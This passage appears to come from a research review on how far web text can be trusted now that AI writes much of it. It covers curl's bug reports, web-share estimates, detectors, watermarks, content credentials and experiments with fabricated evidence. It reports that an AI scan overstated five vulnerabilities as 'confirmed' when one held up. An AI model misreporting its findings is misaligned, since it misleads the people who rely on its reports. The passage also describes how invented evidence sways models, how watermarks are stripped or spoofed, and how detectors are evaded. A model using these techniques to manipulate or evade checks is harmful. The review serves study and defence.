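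According to LWN, a news site covering free software, Stenberg tried several remedies. Reporters had to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because people could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. The project closed the bounty on 1 February 2026.

Then the reports improved. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), an April post on Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se, they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and almost all showed signs of AI, but fabrications were no longer a problem. The team confirmed 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. More of the remaining reports than before identified an ordinary bug. By October, in *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg was refusing to call such reports "slop" because they were typically accurate, "even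 if much too wordy".

Closing the bounty had removed the financial incentive to fabricate reports, and AI tools had also become better at finding flaws. The timing alone can't show which mattered more. But in an informal poll, people from more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend. Curl closing its own bounty is unlikely to explain the trend in those projects, so better tools probably caused much of it.

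Rejecting every report that sounded machine-written would have saved the team a lot of time in 2025, but by mid-2026 it would have left real vulnerabilities in the program. A reproducer, a short piece of code that triggers the flaw, is a better guide. Stenberg notes in posts collected in daniel.haxx.se's *Tag Archives* that reproducers used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work and now take "a prompt or two". They are still good evidence because the team can run them and see whether they trigger the flaw.

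A model's own assurance is much weaker evidence. In May 2026, a scan of curl with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but the curl team accepted one after several hours of checking.

Assessing reports is now the main burden. Stenberg estimates that each one takes hours to days, and that the better ones take longer. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to file less serious reports in public so that outsiders can help assess them, as Stenberg explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). A long report once suggested that the reporter had taken trouble, but curl's disclosure policy now asks reporters to explain problems briefly in their "own human voice" rather than paste in long AI-generated explanations.

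### Readers of a single message

Employers on Freelancer.com adjusted within months, but people reading a single message seem much less wary. In Zhu and Molnar's email experiment, ChatGPT wrote all the emails, with light editing, yet readers showed no suspicion when nobody mentioned AI.

Zhu and Molnar told another group that the email might be entirely the sender's work or entirely a chatbot's. These participants gave the sender an average standardised rating of 0.13, compared with 0.39 from participants who believed the sender had written the email and −0.94 from those who believed a chatbot had. Uncertainty therefore lowered the rating by only about a fifth of the gap between the other two groups, as if participants thought there was a 19% chance that a chatbot was responsible. For a job applicant's cover letter, the figure was 14%. Participants may have thought a chatbot was more likely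 than these figures suggest but been reluctant to penalise a sender who might be honest. Greater familiarity with AI tools made no measurable difference.

The contrast with Freelancer.com probably comes from what each reader sees. An employer there receives dozens of proposals for one job, can notice that many have suddenly become well tailored, and has money at stake. Zhu and Molnar's participants read one email from an imaginary person. Someone reading a single web page is in a similar position but has less reason to worry about offending the writer.

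Readers who do become suspicious still have trouble spotting machine-written text. Zhu and Molnar cite several experiments, including one by Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*. As the title indicates, people's rules of thumb are unreliable, and readers may even find a model's text "more human than human".

Telltale signs also change as writers react to them. Use of the verb "delve" in major scholarly databases rose by more than 1,500% between 2022 and 2024, then fell after people identified it as a mark of ChatGPT. In a University of Amsterdam master's thesis, *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, Mezeklieva (2026) tested how long writers could keep avoiding such signs. Participants took turns editing a news article, each trying to make it look more human than the output of a simulated model that had already learned the previous participants'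 tricks.

In every planned round, the participants found changes that they thought worked. But Mezeklieva relied on the participants' own judgement of whether the edits had helped, so the experiment doesn't show that other readers would have been convinced. The vocabulary also became steadily less varied. If writers outside the experiment react the same way, they will give up some of their variety of language for a signal that anyone can ask a model to imitate.

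### Evidence about a sender and evidence for a claim

Most of this evidence concerns a sender's ability or sincerity, not the accuracy of particular claims. Tailoring a proposal stopped predicting good work on Freelancer.com, but neither study of the platform checked whether the proposals contained more false statements.

The curl reports are the most similar to web claims, because each one asserts that a particular program has a flaw. They became more accurate even as AI took over the writing. However, the curl team can test the reports it receives, while readers of a web page often can't test what they read.

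## Measuring how much of the web is machine-written, and whether origin can be established

Readers who can't test a page's claims may instead try to find out whether a machine wrote it. That would help if machine-written pages were much less accurate than others and readers could reliably recognise them.

### A sample of new websites

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled pages from the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of saved web pages. They used stratified sampling, which draws separately from each group so that large groups don't dominate the sample. For each of the 33 months from August 2022 to May 2025, they aimed for 10,000 addresses, took at most one from any site, and used the earliest saved copy. They kept only the longest paragraph of each page, and dropped the page if that paragraph had fewer than 100 words or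 wasn't in English.

They then ran the paragraphs through Pangram v3, a commercial AI-text detector (a classifier that estimates whether a language model wrote a text). Pangram also has a middle category for human writing that a model helped with. By the first half of 2025, it classed about 35% of newly published sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from almost none before ChatGPT's release.

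Dolezal and colleagues also tested six common beliefs about how AI text affects the web. For each belief, they checked whether a related measure correlated with the monthly share of AI text. The data supported two of them. As AI text increased, pages became more similar in content (a correlation of 0.47) and more positive in tone (0.56). AI sites were 33% more similar to one another than other sites were, and their average score for positive tone was about twice as high. The similarity measure compares subject and meaning and doesn't show whether pages agree on facts. Still, this result gives some support to the worry that many pages written by a few models are less independent than they look.

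The study found no significant support for the other four beliefs. Pages didn't link less to outside sources, and they weren't more padded, judging by how far a compression program could shrink them. Writing styles didn't measurably converge, although 83% of the American adults surveyed thought they had. Factual errors didn't become more common either, although 75% believed they were running into more.

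### Machine origin as evidence of falsehood

To measure errors, Dolezal and colleagues had a language model pick out up to five checkable claims from each site, such as dates and statistics. Fifty paid annotators then searched for evidence on these claims. The share they found false fell slightly as AI text increased, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

This is reassuring, but the test was small. Each annotator handled five articles, so the study had at most 1,250 judgements, or about 38 a month. Suppose 5% of checkable claims on human-written pages are false, and twice that on AI pages. As the AI share grew from nothing to 35%, the overall error rate would rise only from 5% to 6.75%. Chance alone moves a rate based on 38 claims by about 3.5 percentage points in a typical month, so the study could easily have missed an error rate on AI pages that was double the human one.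 Still, the result counts against the belief that AI has flooded the web with checkable falsehoods.

Even if machine-written pages have twice the error rate, learning that a machine wrote a page would raise the chance that a given claim on it is false only from 5% to 10%, so machine origin is weak evidence of falsehood. On these numbers, an assistant that rejected every machine-written page would discard nine true claims for every false one.

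The study is less useful for claims that nobody can check. Annotators could answer that there was not enough evidence, and those answers didn't count as errors. Invented lead readings from a private house would have received that answer, if the model had picked them out at all. Origin matters more for this kind of claim, though even a machine-worded page can report real readings.

### Newer estimates

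Estimates of how much of the web is machine-written range from a tenth to a half, mostly because researchers have counted different things.

Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reported the marketing firm Graphite's analysis of 65,000 articles. Machine-written articles briefly outnumbered human-written ones in November 2024, and the two then stayed about level. Axios contrasts this with a forecast in a 2022 Europol report that 90% of online content would be AI-generated by 2026.

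In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) studied English pages of any age for the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They sampled Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers use for training. In July 2026, 10% of the pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. The figure was over a third among pages published after ChatGPT's release, but Pew notes in its methodology that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and that these aren't a random subset.

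In the largest and newest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. After correcting for the detectors' mistakes, they estimate that about 24% of pages now contain text that AI wrote or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

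| Study | What it counted | Date | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, reporting Graphite | New articles | Late 2024 to 2025 | About half |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English sites | First half of 2025 | About 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated English pages from after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | Over a third |
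| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age in any language | August 2026 | About 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages of any age | August 2026 | About 33% |

AI text is spread so unevenly that its overall share is a poor guide to any particular page. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 29.5% of pages on .com addresses contain AI text, compared with around 6% on .gov and .edu. They also ranked sites by how many well-linked sites link to them. On the highest-ranked sites, which include Wikimedia and the European Union, 11.6% of pages contain AI text, compared with 27.5% on the lowest-ranked 90%, which are mostly small businesses, local groups and personal pages. The lowest-ranked 99% account for almost four fifths of the growth in AI text since 2021. An anonymous article about window frames would probably be on one of these lower-ranked sites, where a reader has few other clues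 to its reliability.

Longer web pages are now more likely to contain AI text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 30% of pages of 300 words or more contain it, compared with 15% of pages under 150 words. But they assumed that detectors catch the same proportion of AI text at every length. Detectors usually do worse on short texts, so the real gap may be smaller.

### How a detector's errors distort the count

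A detector makes two kinds of mistake. It flags some human pages and misses some machine-written ones. If *p* is the true share of AI pages, *s* the share of AI pages that the detector catches (its sensitivity) and *f* the share of human pages that it wrongly flags (its false-positive rate), then

share flagged = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (share flagged − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

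This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists developed for medical screening tests. Visokay and colleagues use a more complex model built on the same relationship, with separate error rates for different languages and kinds of site.

The free version of Pangram's detector catches an estimated 72.5% of fully AI-generated English text and wrongly flags an estimated 4.5% of human pages. If it flags 200 of 1,000 English pages, the corrected share of AI pages is (0.20 − 0.045) / (0.725 − 0.045), or 22.8%. The sample then contains 228 AI pages, of which the detector catches 165, and 772 human pages, of which it flags 35.

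The raw count is slightly too low in this case, but would be far too high on a web with little AI text. If the detector flagged 60 pages out of 1,000, only about 22 of the 1,000 would really be AI pages, and nearly three quarters of the flags would be wrong. At a true share of about 14%, false flags and missed AI pages cancel out. An uncorrected series therefore overstates the AI share early on and understates it later, which makes the growth look slower than it was.

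The correction is accurate only if the error rates used in it are accurate. Visokay and colleagues set the detector's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 1% of the human text in a benchmark, a standard collection of labelled examples. They then ran it on web pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text, and it flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. Wrong flags tended to cluster on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. Using the benchmark's 1% in the formula would raise the estimate in the example from 22.8% to 26.6%.

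Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody has a large set of web pages known to be machine-written. Visokay and colleagues had to use benchmarks, and they left out any that the detector had seen in training. Including those benchmarks would have raised the detector's apparent sensitivity to about 90% and lowered the estimate in the example to 18%.

These errors may also explain why Bestvater and colleagues at Pew found AI text on 10% of English pages, while Visokay and colleagues, using the same free detector on the same archive a month later, estimate 33%. Pew probably set a stricter threshold, since it flagged only about 1% of .com pages from 2021, against 5.2% of the early English .com pages in Visokay and colleagues' larger study. A stricter threshold also misses more AI text. With a false-positive rate of 1%, Pew's 10% is consistent with a true share of 33% only if its detector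 caught about 28% of AI pages. If it caught 72.5%, the true share would be about 13%. The higher estimate deserves more weight because Visokay and colleagues measured false positives on the web itself, but the gap is too wide to treat either number as settled.

### What a detector shows about one page

Estimating how many pages contain AI text is easier than judging a single page, because researchers can estimate a detector's errors across a large sample and subtract them. The chance that a flag on a single page is correct depends on how common AI text is among similar pages. If a third of English-only pages contain AI text, a page flagged by the free Pangram detector has about an 89% chance of containing it. On a .gov page, where AI text is much rarer, the chance is only about 57%. On a bilingual page it is about 39%, so most flags there would be wrong.

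The best commercial detectors do much better. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 pages from before 2022, and it flagged two. Their figures imply that it caught about 87% of the machine-written English text in a benchmark. A positive result from such a detector is strong evidence that a model produced much of the wording. However, people may since have picked up writing habits from the models they read and use, and a test on pages from before 2022 wouldn't measure any false positives this causes.

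Other detectors do well on benchmarks but fail on the web. Binoculars, a free detector that needs no training examples, looks for text that language models find unusually predictable. It caught 73% of the machine-written text in the same benchmark, but estimates from the fitted model suggest it did little better than guessing on actual web pages.

A second detector adds less information if it tends to miss the same texts as the first. Pangram 4 missed 36% of the benchmark texts that the free Pangram model had missed, but only 4% of those the free model had caught. Visokay and colleagues left Pangram 4 out of their estimate because including both models would have counted much of the same evidence twice.

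Deciding what counts as machine-written is also difficult. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, recorded 99 people as they wrote more than 350 texts, mostly with a language model's help. Participants could ask the model to continue or revise a passage, and the software logged every prompt and edit, so the researchers could tell whether each word came from the person, the model or both. They found that detectors often do well under one definition of AI text and poorly under another. The definition matters because an essay polished by a model would break the rules of a university that bans all AI use, but not those of a journal that allows language polishing.

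Visokay and colleagues used these texts to compare detectors. In the co-written texts, the model had typically written about three quarters of the words. The free Pangram detector flagged 94% of them, and Binoculars flagged 34%. The Pangram detectors also flagged at least a quarter of the texts in which a model had written less than a quarter of the words. A chemist who wrote up real experiments and had a model fix a few sentences might well get the same flag as someone who made everything up.

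In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review, days after the award, when a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI. In a case like this, the detector's result is a reason to ask for drafts and notes, which can support or weaken the denial in a way a second detector score can't.

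A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. An English-only page that the free Pangram model doesn't flag still has about a 12% chance of containing AI text. In other languages, the model catches only 36% of machine-written text, so a negative result shows very little. A writer can also evade detection by rewording a text and retesting it until the detector no longer flags it.

### Potthast's objection, and the limits of detection

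Potthast argues that most research on detectors has misunderstood the problem. Scholars of disputed authorship distinguish attribution, which means picking the most likely writer from a fixed list, from verification, which means determining whether a particular author wrote a text. Attribution only requires ranking the candidates, while verification requires telling one author apart from all others, whom no sample can represent.

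Detector benchmarks usually treat the task as attribution with two candidate authors, humans and machines. Potthast objects that neither group can be sampled properly, because there are too many human writers, new models keep appearing, and one model can write in many styles depending on its instructions. Some detectors may score well only because they have learned accidental features of a benchmark, such as leftover formatting. Potthast would therefore treat each model as a separate author of a text and ask whether that model wrote it. A "no" would rule out only that model, so another model or a person could still have written the text.

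Verification has its own weaknesses. A classic method called Unmasking splits two texts into 500-word chunks and trains a classifier to tell one text's chunks from the other's by how often they use common words. It then repeatedly removes the most revealing words and retrains the classifier. If one author wrote both texts, the classifier's accuracy falls quickly, because the texts differ in only a few habits. The method needs several thousand words, far more than most web pages have. Potthast's group also found that replacing about 3% of a text's words, chosen carefully, could cause an automatic classifier to attribute two texts by one author to different people.

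The results for Pangram 4 count against part of this argument. The 20,100 early pages came from a wide variety of human writers, and the detector wrongly flagged almost none of them, so it evidently works well on writers it wasn't trained on. The argument is stronger for machine-written text, because nobody can test a detector on models that don't exist yet.

Detection also has a mathematical limit. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proved that even the best possible detector gets worse as machine text becomes more like human text. The limit depends on the total variation distance *d* between the two, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The chance that a detector ranks a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one is at most ½ + *d* − *d*²/2. For a distance of 0.5 the limit is 87.5%, and for 0.1 it is 59.5%, not far above guessing.

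The theorem doesn't establish how large the distance is or will become. Longer texts are also easier to classify, since small differences add up over many sentences. Potthast reports that GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 already match human writing on one measure of variety, based on three-letter sequences, while many other models fall short. Detectors can use other differences, and Pangram 4's results suggest that many remain.

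### Statistical watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that the company running a model adds to text as it is written, so identifying the text later doesn't depend on guessing from its style. The best-known text watermark is Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which the company uses in Gemini and described in *Nature* in 2024.

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or part of a word, from a list of options with different probabilities. SynthID-Text uses a secret key and the preceding few tokens to give every option scores that look random. It then draws several candidates according to the model's probabilities, runs a knockout tournament in which the higher score wins, and adds the winning token to the text. A reader notices nothing, but anyone with the key can recompute the scores and see that they are higher than expected by chance.

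A simplified version with two candidates and scores of 0 or 1 shows why this works. In ordinary text, half the tokens score 1. If the system picks the higher-scoring of two different candidates, three quarters do. Over 200 tokens, that is about seven standard errors above chance, which would almost never happen by accident.

The method depends on there being more than one plausible next token. When only one makes sense, as in the middle of a chemical name or a quotation, both candidates are the same token and the tournament changes nothing. If that happened at half the positions, the excess would fall to about 3.5 standard errors. Watermarks are therefore weakest on short, factual answers.

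In its largest published test, Google DeepMind compared user ratings for nearly 20 million Gemini responses with and without the watermark, and the ratings were about equal. This shows that the watermark doesn't make responses noticeably worse for users, but it doesn't show that the watermark survives on the web. Having another model paraphrase or translate the text can remove most of the watermark. People who run a freely downloadable model on their own computers can leave it out.

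A positive watermark test is good evidence that a model using the matching key produced much of the text. It isn't quite proof, because researchers have shown that an attacker who queries a watermarked model many times can learn to imitate some kinds of watermark and put them on other text. A positive result also isn't evidence about whether the text is true.

A missing watermark is very weak evidence that a page contains no AI text. Suppose 33% of pages contain AI text and a fifth of those carry a watermark that is still detectable. Finding no watermark would lower the chance that a page contains AI text only from 33% to 28%. To check for watermarks, an assistant would also need access to each company's key or checking service.

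### Signed content credentials

Detectors and watermarks help identify machine-generated content, while content credentials let a source identify itself. The main standard for these credentials comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC.

The publisher's software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content. It puts the hash in a record along with statements about who made the content and with what tools, and signs the record with a secret key. A certificate links that key to a named organisation. Anyone can check that the signature is valid and that the content still matches the hash.

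The standard suits photographs and videos better than text, because their files can store the record. When someone copies a paragraph into an email, the record is lost. The standard can hide the record in plain text as invisible characters, but software that cleans up text can easily remove them. Assistants that receive only extracted passages would not receive a signature attached to the original page.

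Credentials can fail even where they are well suited. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any indication of where it came from. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its camera credentials after a photographer got a camera to put a valid signature on an image it hadn't captured.

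A valid signature shows that whoever controls the key vouched for this exact content. It doesn't show that the content is true or that a person wrote it, since a health agency can sign a page that a model drafted. A signature can still be more useful to a reader than knowing whether a person or a model wrote the page, because it identifies a source with a reputation to lose. If the laboratory in the lead-paint example signed its reports, an assistant that already knew the laboratory's key could confirm that a report came from it without telephoning anyone.

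A failed signature check shows that something has changed since signing, though the change may be harmless. A missing signature shows very little, because hardly any text on the web has one. It would be informative only if the publisher were known to sign everything, as the seller's silence is informative in Milgrom's model.

Dolezal and colleagues suggest relying more on credentials that verify human origin, since watermarks are easy to get around and detectors may become less reliable. For text, however, a person can paste in a model's words and sign them, so a signature is better evidence of who takes responsibility for the text than of who wrote it.

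### The European duty to mark AI-generated content

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output, including text, in a form that software can detect. The marking must be effective and robust as far as is technically feasible. Tools that only help with standard editing, or that don't substantially change what the user wrote, are exempt.

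The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until 2 February 2027 to comply with the marking duty. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on a shorter extension, to 2 December 2026. The Commission also had experts draw up a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. Its first draft, from December 2025, accepted that no single technique is enough and called for combining signed records with invisible watermarks.

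Publishers have a separate duty to tell readers when AI has generated or manipulated a text that informs the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can therefore legally publish a machine-drafted article without a label, so European readers can't assume that an unlabelled article was written by a human. The exemption does require someone to answer for the text, which matters more than who or what drafted it to a reader deciding whether to believe it.

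## Experiments on single documents: which features of a text persuade a model

When an assistant can't establish where a page came from, it often has only the text to help it decide how far to believe the page. To test whether effort cues influence that decision, researchers change a feature of a text and see whether a model's answer changes. The results of two prominent studies seem to conflict. In one from 2024, models largely ignored scientific references and extra information. In one from January 2026, longer and more specific evidence led models to believe claims they otherwise rejected.

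### Choosing between real web pages

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, built ConflictingQA, a set of disputed yes-or-no questions written by GPT-4, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They searched Google for pages on both sides and kept the most relevant passage from each page, but only if two models agreed on which answer it supported. The version they used for Llama 2 had 238 questions and 2,208 passages averaging 365 words.

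In each test, a model received a question, one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no". It had to answer yes or no using only the two texts, which came without web addresses or dates. A passage's win rate is the share of its tests in which the model gave the answer that the passage supports:

win rate = tests in which the model sides with the passage / all tests that include the passage

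The researchers paired each passage with at least five passages taking the opposite side, and ran every pairing in both orders because the order of the texts can influence a model. If a passage warning about aspartame were paired with six reassuring ones, it would go through 12 tests, and nine "yes" answers would give it a win rate of 75%.

Alexander Wan and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude Instant v1, Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna v1.5 and WizardLM v1.2, all now obsolete. They first looked for features of the original passages that were associated with high win rates. They found no relationship between win rate and either readability or the number of different words. Win rate was strongly related to how similar the passage was in meaning to the question for every model except GPT-4, and the GPT-4 analysis had only 38 passages.

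The researchers then edited the "yes" passages, mostly by having Claude rewrite them, and measured the win rates again. For comparison, they also added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Adding scientific references, extra information or an author's contact details generally made no difference or lowered the win rate, as did making the text sound more confident, technical or objective. Edits that tied a passage more closely to the question raised its win rate, even edits as small as stating at the top which question the text was about.

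Relevance is a poor basis for choosing between pages, since a fabricator can stick to the question as easily as an honest writer. Alexander Wan and colleagues also see the models' indifference to references and tone as a fault, because people treat these as signs of credibility. They suggest training models to judge more like people. That advice looks doubtful, because in this experiment a model had added the references on request, and the tested models were right to ignore them. But a model that ignores every reference will also miss the ones worth opening.

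In the test of extra information, Claude was instructed to add six sentences that were on the general topic but had no bearing on the answer. In the lead-paint article, that would mean adding a history of sash windows rather than more lead readings. The result therefore shows little about how models respond to relevant detail.

Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) object in *MILLSTONE* that ConflictingQA's questions aren't neutral, and that models tend to agree with whatever a question implies. That tendency alone can't explain why some edits worked and others didn't, since the question was the same each time. But if the wording already inclined a model to answer "yes", an edit to a "yes" passage had less room to raise the passage's win rate.

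### Invented evidence for false claims

*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to fabricated evidence. (This is Herun Wan, not the Alexander Wan who led the earlier study.) The researchers had GPT-4.1 turn real news articles on eight subjects into 4,800 false claims. A third were easy to recognise as false, a third mixed truth with invention, and the hardest third stayed close to the article but distorted it. For each claim, GPT-4.1 also invented three short pieces of supporting evidence and revised them over several rounds in response to criticism from another copy of the model.

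The researchers then asked seven models, counting one that they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, how strongly they believed each claim on a scale from 1 to 5. Without evidence, the models mostly rejected the claims, and GPT-5 gave the hard ones an average of 1.94. The first drafts of the evidence lowered GPT-5's average to 1.72, but after three rounds of revision the evidence raised it to 3.91.

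Across all the models, refined evidence raised belief by an average of 93%. That percentage is hard to interpret because the scale starts at 1, and the same answers on a scale from 0 to 4 would give a much larger increase. The share of claims a model rejected is easier to interpret. If a score of 3 or below counts as rejection, GPT-5 rejected 95% of the hard claims without evidence but only 26% with evidence from the third round.

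An appendix to the study shows how the evidence changed as GPT-4.1 revised it. The last row of this table adds GPT-5's average belief in the hard claims.

| | First draft | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 22.7 | 41.8 | 50.6 | 52.3 |
| Includes a date or time | 3.8% | 35.4% | 43.8% | 45.8% |
| Names one of five major news outlets | 0.8% | 17.4% | 26.5% | 28.2% |
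| Names one of five scientific journals | 1.5% | 3.3% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5's belief in hard claims (1 to 5) | 1.72 | 3.57 | 3.91 | 3.97 |

Effort cues and belief rose together, and both rose most in the first round. But the revisions also changed what the evidence said. For the false claim that a solar eclipse would disrupt mobile phones across Latin America, the first draft of the evidence was a casual comment from someone surprised to hear this. By the third round, it had become a report that a named Chilean broadcaster had interviewed astronomers who expected brief disruptions. The later version is longer and more specific, but it also describes interviews that would support the claim if they had happened, so the study can't separate the effect of effort cues from the effect of stronger evidence.

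Two misinformation experts also found the evidence convincing. They rated 200 pieces without looking anything up, gave them an average of 3.79 out of 5, and judged 89.5% at least moderately credible. The models were therefore in much the same position as a person who can't check other sources. An assistant that can search could try to find the broadcast.

Some increase in belief was reasonable, because most reports that name a broadcaster and describe an interview are probably honest, but the models may have moved too far. If a score near 2 means roughly a 20% chance that a claim is true, and a score near 4 roughly 80%, GPT-5's odds rose from 1:4 to 4:1. That implies a likelihood ratio of 16 for the evidence as a whole, which is high for three short paragraphs that nobody has checked.

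GPT-5 may have treated the three pieces as independent, even though they all came from one model with one purpose. If so, each piece would need a ratio of only about 2.5. But a single piece of third-round evidence raised GPT-5's belief scores by 85%, so mistaken independence can explain only a small part of the shift.

Step-by-step reasoning made Qwen-turbo, the only model the researchers tested both with and without it, more susceptible to refined evidence. Without evidence, the model gave the hard claims about the same score with reasoning as without it (2.03 and 2.09). With refined evidence, it gave them 4.05 with reasoning and 3.36 without. Herun Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models build on the premises they are given and favour a coherent story over their prior knowledge.

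Models were also harder to persuade on some subjects than others. With refined evidence, GPT-5 gave hard health claims an average score of 3.21 and hard sports claims 4.08. Herun Wan and colleagues attribute such differences to safety training, which tends to concentrate on health. Models may instead have learned a lot of general medicine but not the details of a particular match. If so, invented detail will be most persuasive on obscure subjects, where models have little knowledge to check it against.

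The shifts in belief sometimes affected the model's advice. The researchers asked GPT-5 a practical question, such as whether to get vaccinated, related to each of 800 claims that it had rejected without evidence and accepted with it. The evidence changed GPT-5's advice in 29% of these cases. The proportion across all claims would probably be lower, because these were all claims on which the evidence had changed GPT-5's verdict.

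### A warning about intent

Herun Wan and colleagues argue that a system should consider the purpose of evidence that is hard to disprove. They propose having a second model read the claim and the evidence, explain how the evidence might change people's beliefs, and write a warning. The system receives this warning before the evidence.

The warnings helped, but how much depended on which model wrote them. With refined evidence, GPT-5's average belief in the hard claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81 when GPT-4.1 wrote the warnings, but only to 3.37 when GPT-5 wrote them and 3.51 when Qwen2.5-72B did. GPT-4.1 had also written the false evidence, which may have helped it recognise the pattern, and a real system would rarely have that advantage.

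A more serious problem is that the second model's instructions are to issue a warning if the evidence implies that the claim is true, which honest evidence also does. To check that models can recognise deceptive intent, the researchers had GPT-5 classify the fabricated evidence, and it labelled about 99% as directly or indirectly supporting the claim. This shows that GPT-5 can recognise when a text supports a claim, but not that it can tell whether the text is honest.

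If nearly all supporting evidence triggers a warning, the warning has a likelihood ratio close to 1, but it may still lower a model's belief in every claim. That would look like success on this dataset, because every claim in it is false and a model that believed nothing would get a perfect score. An assistant also has to believe true claims, such as those of a chemist who really ran the experiments.

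### Why the results differ

The two studies probably disagree because they changed different things. The references and padding in ConflictingQA were meant to leave a passage's argument unchanged, while the revisions in *The Facade of Truth* turned a passing remark into a report of expert testimony. Both results would follow if a model ignored added references and padding but accepted whatever a text reports. Such a model would give little weight to the thirty references at the end of the lead-paint article but would accept its lead readings as true.

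The studies also differed in how much other evidence the model saw. A ConflictingQA passage was already hundreds of words long and was set against an opposing passage of similar length, so one more reference could add little. In the later study, the false claims started with no support and the prompt contained no arguments against them, so the model had only about 150 words of invented evidence and its own knowledge to go on.

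A choice between two answers can also hide a change that a rating would show. Suppose an edit lowers a model's probability of answering "yes" from 90% to 60%. If the model always gives its more likely answer, it will still answer "yes" and the win rate will stay the same. When Alexander Wan and colleagues asked models to rate the credibility of single passages from one to five, the ratings had little connection with the win rates. Asking a model how credible a page is may therefore not reveal whether the page will sway its answer.

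The age of the models explains less than one might expect. The later study included GPT-3.5-turbo, which is about as old as the models in ConflictingQA. Refined evidence raised GPT-3.5-turbo's average belief in hard claims from 2.39 to 4.07, about as much as it raised GPT-5's. Today's best models are well ahead of GPT-5 and may resist such evidence better.

Real arguments, like invented ones, can change a model's position. Triedman and Shmatikov took human-written arguments on 107 public controversies from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, reworded the questions neutrally, and compared nine models' positions with and without the arguments. Without them, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It always favoured removal after reading only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97% of the time after reading only arguments against it.

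A single dissenting argument could have a large effect. When Llama 3.1 405B was given only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, its answers about the law were always negative. Adding one argument in favour cut the share of negative answers to 6.7%. Many of these questions have no correct answer, so a model that changes its position isn't necessarily making a mistake, but a persuasive page of false claims can sway it in the same way.

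In *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) got several newer models to endorse claims backed by invented statistics and case studies. But they also instructed the models to adopt the claims, so the experiment doesn't show how persuasive the evidence was on its own.

### Detail and confidence

A better test of effort cues would keep the answer the same and vary how much detail surrounds it. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, did roughly this with science questions and two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. They wrote pairs of supporting texts in which both texts contained the correct answer. In one pair, one text was highly specific and the other general. Other pairs varied the reputation of the source, the age of the findings, and whether the evidence came from a controlled experiment or a witness.

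Both models reported higher confidence when they received the stronger text, but their answers were more accurate with the general text. Kim and colleagues suggest that the stronger text's extra detail made the answer harder to pick out. An assistant that behaved this way would sound more certain after reading a detailed page without being more likely to be right.

The rise in confidence also depended on how the researchers measured it. It appeared in the numbers the models stated and in how often several sampled answers agreed, but not reliably in the probabilities the models assigned to the words of their answers. Detail may therefore affect a model's stated confidence more than its underlying prediction.

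In another test, Kim and colleagues supplied texts that reached the right answer by guesswork or from a vague memory. GPT-3.5-turbo answered 67% of the science questions correctly with no evidence, 84% with a proper explanation and 85% with a lucky guess. Its average stated confidence was 94% with the explanation and 84% with the guess. The difference in quality evidently affected the model's confidence, but not how readily it adopted the answer.

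These texts all contained correct answers, while the claims in *The Facade of Truth* were all false. Judging whether models give detail the right weight would require both true and false texts, because a likelihood ratio compares how often detail appears in each.

### Being cited by an AI search engine

Website owners have a commercial interest in what persuades models. Generative engine optimisation means changing a page so that AI search engines cite it more often or use more of its text. According to Triedman and Shmatikov, *GEO*, a 2024 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues, found that adding statistics and quotations to a text was highly effective at making it more prominent in these engines' results.

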